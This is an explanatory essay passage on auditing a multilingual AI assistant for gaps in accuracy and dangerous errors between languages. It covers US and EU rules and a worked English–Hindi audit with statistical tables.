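A margin for overall accuracy doesn't limit dangerous errors. Suppose the assistant is wrong 10% of the time in both English and Hindi, but 0.1% of its English answers and 2.5% of its Hindi answers are dangerous. The accuracy gap is zero, yet Hindi speakers are 25 times as likely to get a dangerous answer.

The auditor therefore needs a separate, much smaller limit for dangerous errors, and many more questions to test it. If the auditor finds no dangerous errors in n randomly chosen questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 questions. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions with no dangerous errors. The auditor should focus on topics where a wrong answer could do serious harm, and report those results separately from everyday questions.

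The assistant should also have to meet a minimum standard in each language. As the FDA points out, two drugs can perform alike because both work or because neither does. An assistant that is right 60% of the time in both English and Hindi would pass any equivalence test with enough questions. A company could also close a gap by making its English answers worse.

If the minimum is 85%, the auditor would check that the lower end of the interval for accuracy is above 85% in each language. The minimum could be based on how well local pharmacists or advisers answer the same questions. But that would give users a lower standard where professionals are scarce or overworked, so experts should also name errors that no assistant may make anywhere.

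### What the law requires

US health rules come closest to requiring equal quality across languages. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, the online federal regulations, as of July 20, 2026) applies to hospitals and other "covered entities", mostly organisations that receive federal health funding. They must take "reasonable steps" to give people with limited English meaningful access, and their language help must be free, "accurate and timely". If they use machine translation where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must review the result. HHS, the US health department, adds in a letter about the rule that accurate translation depends on allowing for dialects and regional expressions.

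It isn't clear how the rule applies to an assistant that writes its answer directly in Hindi, since there is no English text to translate. A human reviewer could hardly check every reply before a patient sees it. The rule probably doesn't cover an AI company whose app people use at home.

Other US rules now rely less on the kind of evidence an audit produces. An audit can show disparate impact, meaning that a system serves one group worse whether or not anyone intended it, but it can't show intent. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the civil-rights law that covers discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS (2026) did the same in July. US agencies have long treated some language barriers as national-origin discrimination, so an unintended gap between English and Spanish is now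 harder to challenge under those regulations.

The US consumer-finance regulator made a similar change to its lending rules, which took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the regulator's reading of the law. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued in October. Either way, these rules concern credit, so they wouldn't cover most questions about savings or tax.

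The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must declare that level in the instructions for use. The article doesn't require a separate figure for each language, so a company could declare one average across all languages. A tool sold as a medical device can count as high-risk, but a general assistant that answers questions about savings may not.

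These duties don't apply yet. After a July 2026 amendment, they begin on December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the same article, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, which could eventually include comparisons between languages. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help an auditor study who receives the worst answers.

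None of these rules sets a numerical margin between languages, so an auditor can't justify 3 points by pointing to the law.

### One audit from start to finish

For the imagined assistant, the auditor would compare English with Hindi for users in India, and English with Spanish for users in the United States. Each comparison stays within one country so that the same rules apply in both languages. Before collecting any answers, the auditor would publish a 3-point margin for accuracy, a minimum accuracy of 85% in every language, and a 1-point limit for the gap in missed emergencies.

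Experts then sort the questions by whether the right answer is the same everywhere, depends on the country or depends on the person, and prepare reference answers and rubrics to match. Most of the country-dependent questions include where the user lives, but a smaller set leaves it out.

Half the questions are first written in English and half in Hindi or Spanish, and bilingual specialists check every translation without seeing the assistant's results. The auditor also collects real messages, including romanised Hindi and several varieties of Spanish. Every panel of graders marks the same anchor answers, mixed in with the assistant's, so the auditor can check whether the panels are equally strict.

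The auditor now has 1,200 pairs of English and Hindi answers. Bilingual readers, helped by software, find that 1,050 pairs match in substance and 150 differ. Experts mark both answers in all 150 differing pairs, because those are the likeliest to reveal a gap. They also mark both answers in 300 of the matching pairs, chosen at random:

| Result | All 150 differing pairs | Random 300 of the 1,050 matching pairs |
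|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 20 | 274 |
| Wrong in both | 30 | 23 |
| Right only in English | 55 | 2 |
| Right only in Hindi | 45 | 1 |

The random sample lets the experts estimate how many pairs are wrong in both languages. If they had marked only the differing pairs and assumed that the rest were right, they would have put English accuracy at 94%. But 23 of the 300 sampled pairs were wrong in both languages, which suggests about 80 among all 1,050. With these errors included, accuracy is about 87% in English and 86% in Hindi.

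The sample has to be random, and the auditor should draw it only after the assistant has answered, so that nobody can prepare for the questions that experts will check. Experts should mark the answers against current guidelines, not another model's answers, since models often make the same mistakes. If 1% of the matching answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If the experts find several errors on one topic, such as outdated screening ages, they can then check every answer on that topic.

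Three of the sampled pairs turned out to be right in only one language, perhaps because the readers had missed a difference in a dose. Each sampled pair stands for 3.5 matching pairs, so these have to count in the gap too:

accuracy gap = (55 − 45) / 1,200 + (2 − 1) × 3.5 / 1,200 ≈ 1.1 points

The 90% interval, which allows for the sampling of matching pairs as well as the choice of questions, runs from −0.5 to 2.7 points. The assistant passes the equivalence test, and the experts have marked 900 answers instead of 2,400. But the assistant hasn't been shown to meet the minimum standard of 85% accuracy in either language, because the lower limit is about 84% in English and 83% in Hindi.

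The auditor reports the other measures separately:

| Measure | English | Hindi | 90% interval for the gap | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,200 parallel questions | 86.8% | 85.6% | −0.5 to 2.7 | 3 |
| Missed emergencies in 400 parallel prompts | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.8 to 4.2 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 real messages per language | 88.0% | 80.0% | 5.3 to 10.7 | 3 |

The assistant misses more emergencies in Hindi. The gap may well be over the limit, and on real messages it clearly is. The auditor can compare the original messages with tidied versions to estimate how much of that gap comes from romanised text and how much from differences in what the two groups ask.

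The auditor should also publish how often the assistant was right in only one language, because a small gap can result from many differences that cancel out. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but on nearly 18% of the problems only one of them was right. The imagined assistant answered about 9% of the parallel questions correctly in only one language. A user who asks one of those questions may get a wrong answer when a speaker of the other language would get a right one.

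Singh recommends releasing the result for every question so that others can check the conclusion. If the auditor released the questions, answers and marks, a patients' group that thought a 3-point margin too large could apply its own. The auditor would then need new questions for the next audit, because the company could train its assistant on the old ones.
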